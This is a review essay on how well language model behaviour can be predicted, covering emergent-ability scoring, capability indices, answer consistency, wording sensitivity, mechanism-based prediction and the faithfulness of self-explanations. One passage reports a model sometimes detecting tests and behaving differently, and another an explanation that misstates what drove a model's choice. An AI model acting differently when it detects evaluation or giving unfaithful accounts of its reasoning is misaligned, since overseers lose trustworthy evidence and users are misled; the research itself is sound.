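Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from the scoring. A test that accepts only completely correct answers gives no credit for four right digits out of five. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all five right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, or asked enough questions to measure very low scores, the improvement looked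 much smoother.

Neither side has clearly won. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden jump in a score need not reflect a sudden change in the model. But a smooth curve helps forecasters only if they know beforehand which curve to follow, and people who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer to be right. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

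The record of forecasts is mixed too. OpenAI correctly forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. On another task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Forecasts seem most reliable for abilities that smaller models already have to some degree and that somebody has thought to test.

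Combining many tests gives a steadier trend, but even that trend can change. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes how its models followed a straight line until Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, gained about 8 points in two months, when earlier models had needed about six. Claude Opus 4.7, a later, less capable model, returned to the old line.

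The gap between loss and abilities also matters for policy. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. That is plausible, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at them without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

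### Right once and right every time

Even a perfect forecast of a model's average score would not let us predict how it will answer a particular question. Kelly and colleagues measured how far a model's performance on individual questions can differ from its average. They wrote 136 groups of four easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in each group require the same skill but differ in details like names or layout, and each model answered every question six times.

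The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. A stricter score gives the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The same five averaged 85.8 per cent on this score. The gap between the two scores is wider for weaker models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

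If mistakes were random, the strict scores would be even lower. A model with a 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The best models do better than that because they repeatedly miss the same questions. A mistake that a model always makes is easy to predict once somebody has seen it. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

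These percentages don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. Individual human testers got 91 per cent of the original questions right.

On easy questions, more intelligent models seem to be easier to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 92 per cent on the strict score and the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 19 per cent, so somebody who knows the right answers can predict Astra far better. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's suggestion that intelligence is what makes a system hard to predict fits cases like chess, where the person making the prediction doesn't know the best move.

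### Where the surprises come from

Language models are partly unpredictable because the program that runs them usually picks each word fragment at random, according to the model's probabilities. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and different explanations of those answers. This randomness is not due to opacity, since even someone who understood the model perfectly could only state the odds, and someone who asked the question a few hundred times could estimate them too. Engineers can set the program to always pick the most likely fragment, although rounding differences between computers may still change the result.

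Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which Google's Gemma 3 had to explain computer code containing a function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 tries, claiming, for example, that it went from 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 tries. The original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

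That is easy to see after the experiment, but a long prompt contains hundreds of details that might matter in the same way. Kelly and colleagues found that when one of the 12 best models made any mistakes on a group of questions, the mistakes were usually confined to one of the four versions. A model that passes three versions may therefore still fail the fourth.

A record of a network's past behaviour doesn't cover new kinds of situation. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing how a model works helps to predict what it will do in them. In one task, a fairly small Llama model had to decide whether a price lay between two others. The researchers relied on an existing account, that models check separately whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper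 one. They located the activations that hold these two results. For each new question, they copied those activations into questions the model had already answered correctly, and checked whether it then gave the answers the account implies. If it didn't, they predicted that the model would get the new question wrong.

They compared this with methods that use no account of the mechanism. The best of these was a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations at the end of the question. On familiar questions, the classifier had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.91 for the mechanism-based method. When the researchers changed how the prices were written, such as by using a different currency sign, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.63, while that of the mechanism-based method fell only to 0.86. The mechanism-based method gave the best results in eight of ten such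 tests.

An explanation can therefore improve predictions in cases that a record doesn't cover. However, the tasks were narrow, and researchers already knew at least partly how the model did them. On familiar questions from a broad multiple-choice exam, where they knew very little about the mechanism, the method did slightly worse than the model's own confidence. The method also requires running the model on the new question, so it can detect a probable mistake only after the model has run.

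A record can also mislead if a model detects tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to, and behaves differently in them. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 10,000 tests. If it recognised none of them as tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it does harm in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar cases. If it recognised 9,000 of them, only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it detects no test, and the limit rises to about 3 in 1,000. If it recognised them all, we have no evidence of how it behaves when it detects no test. More tests of the same kind would not help, but it might help to know what the model does with the information that it is in a test.

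### Do a model's own explanations help?

The easiest explanation to obtain is the one a chatbot gives when asked. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed judging such explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, meaning how well they let people infer the model's answers to other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

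GPT-4 failed one such test. It answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslims and pork is uncommon there, but when the researchers asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no. People who relied on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted the models' yes-or-no answers correctly about 80 per cent of the time. How convincing an explanation seemed was almost unrelated to how well it helped people predict the answers.

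It is hard to tell whether 80 per cent is good without knowing how people would have done with no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had other AI models make every prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it. They measured the gain as a share of the largest possible one:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

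where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If it rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanations have delivered 9 of a possible 30 points, which is a gain of 0.3. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients of different ages. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 0.11 and 0.37.

Some of the explanations misled the predictors, though. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading one. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

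A model's self-explanations may help human predictors less than AI ones. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to 700 follow-up questions. They got 430 right without explanations and 444 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. With the same kinds of explanation, a weaker AI judge improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. If larger studies confirm the result for people, a chatbot's explanations mainly make its users more confident.

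### Do tools that look inside help?

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on three tools that read a model's activations, including natural language autoencoders, which describe the activations in sentences. An AI predictor saw a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, such as the new names in Gemma's code, and estimated whether the change would make a large difference to the model's behaviour. Its AUC was 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. Two other predictors also gained nothing from the tools, and one of these predictors did much worse with two of the tools.

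The descriptions usually mentioned both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour. But only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the detail caused the behaviour included a description connecting the two. This may be why the tools failed where Huang and colleagues succeeded. The tools show what information is present, whereas Huang and colleagues started from an account of how the model uses it.

The test was somewhat unfavourable to the tools. It included only behaviours whose causes can be found by changing the prompt, and those causes are often apparent from the conversation. The predictor also couldn't alter the activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment. The tools might be more useful for questions that changing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model acted as it did because it had detected a test. But nobody has a good way to check the answers to those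 questions, so it is discouraging that the tools added nothing where the researchers could check.

Training on past experiments worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of prompt changes and their results. The models became much better at predicting how changes would affect their own behaviour, even in kinds of test not included in the training. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted these effects just as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from the examples and not from any special access a model has to its own workings. Mayne and colleagues had found signs of such access, because a model's own explanations predicted its answers better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. The two studies set different tasks, and whether models have such access is still an open question.

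### Testing an explanation against a long record

In the studies of chatbots' explanations and activation tools, the predictors had very little information. Mayne and colleagues showed theirs one earlier answer, and Karvonen and colleagues showed theirs one conversation. An explanation that helps someone who has seen one answer may be useless to someone who has seen 10,000. Huang and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison, because the classifier they used had learned from many right and wrong answers.

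*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) isolates the effect of an explanation by giving a predictor the same information with and without it. Researchers could make the same comparison after giving every predictor a record of thousands of the model's past answers, including repeated tries and reworded questions. Some predictors would also get the explanation, and others would get an equally long explanation of a different model, to control for the effect of having more to read. None of them would be allowed to run the model. Outsiders would choose the new questions, including some of a kind that isn't in the record.

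Because the model's answers are partly random, the predictors should give probabilities. The value of the explanation, in bits per answer, is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{q_i^{\text{both}}}{q_i^{\text{record}}}$$

where $q_i^{\text{record}}$ is the probability that a predictor with only the record gave to the answer that the model went on to produce, and $q_i^{\text{both}}$ is the same for a predictor who also had the explanation. If the explanation always raised this probability from 0.6 to 0.75, it would be worth about 0.32 bits per answer.

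A clearly positive value on the new kinds of question would show that the explanation adds predictive power, provided that the value stayed positive when the record was ten or a hundred times longer and that the explanation of the wrong model had no such effect. If the value shrank towards zero as the record grew, the explanation would be only a summary of the record, though it could still save an inspector from reading 10,000 answers.
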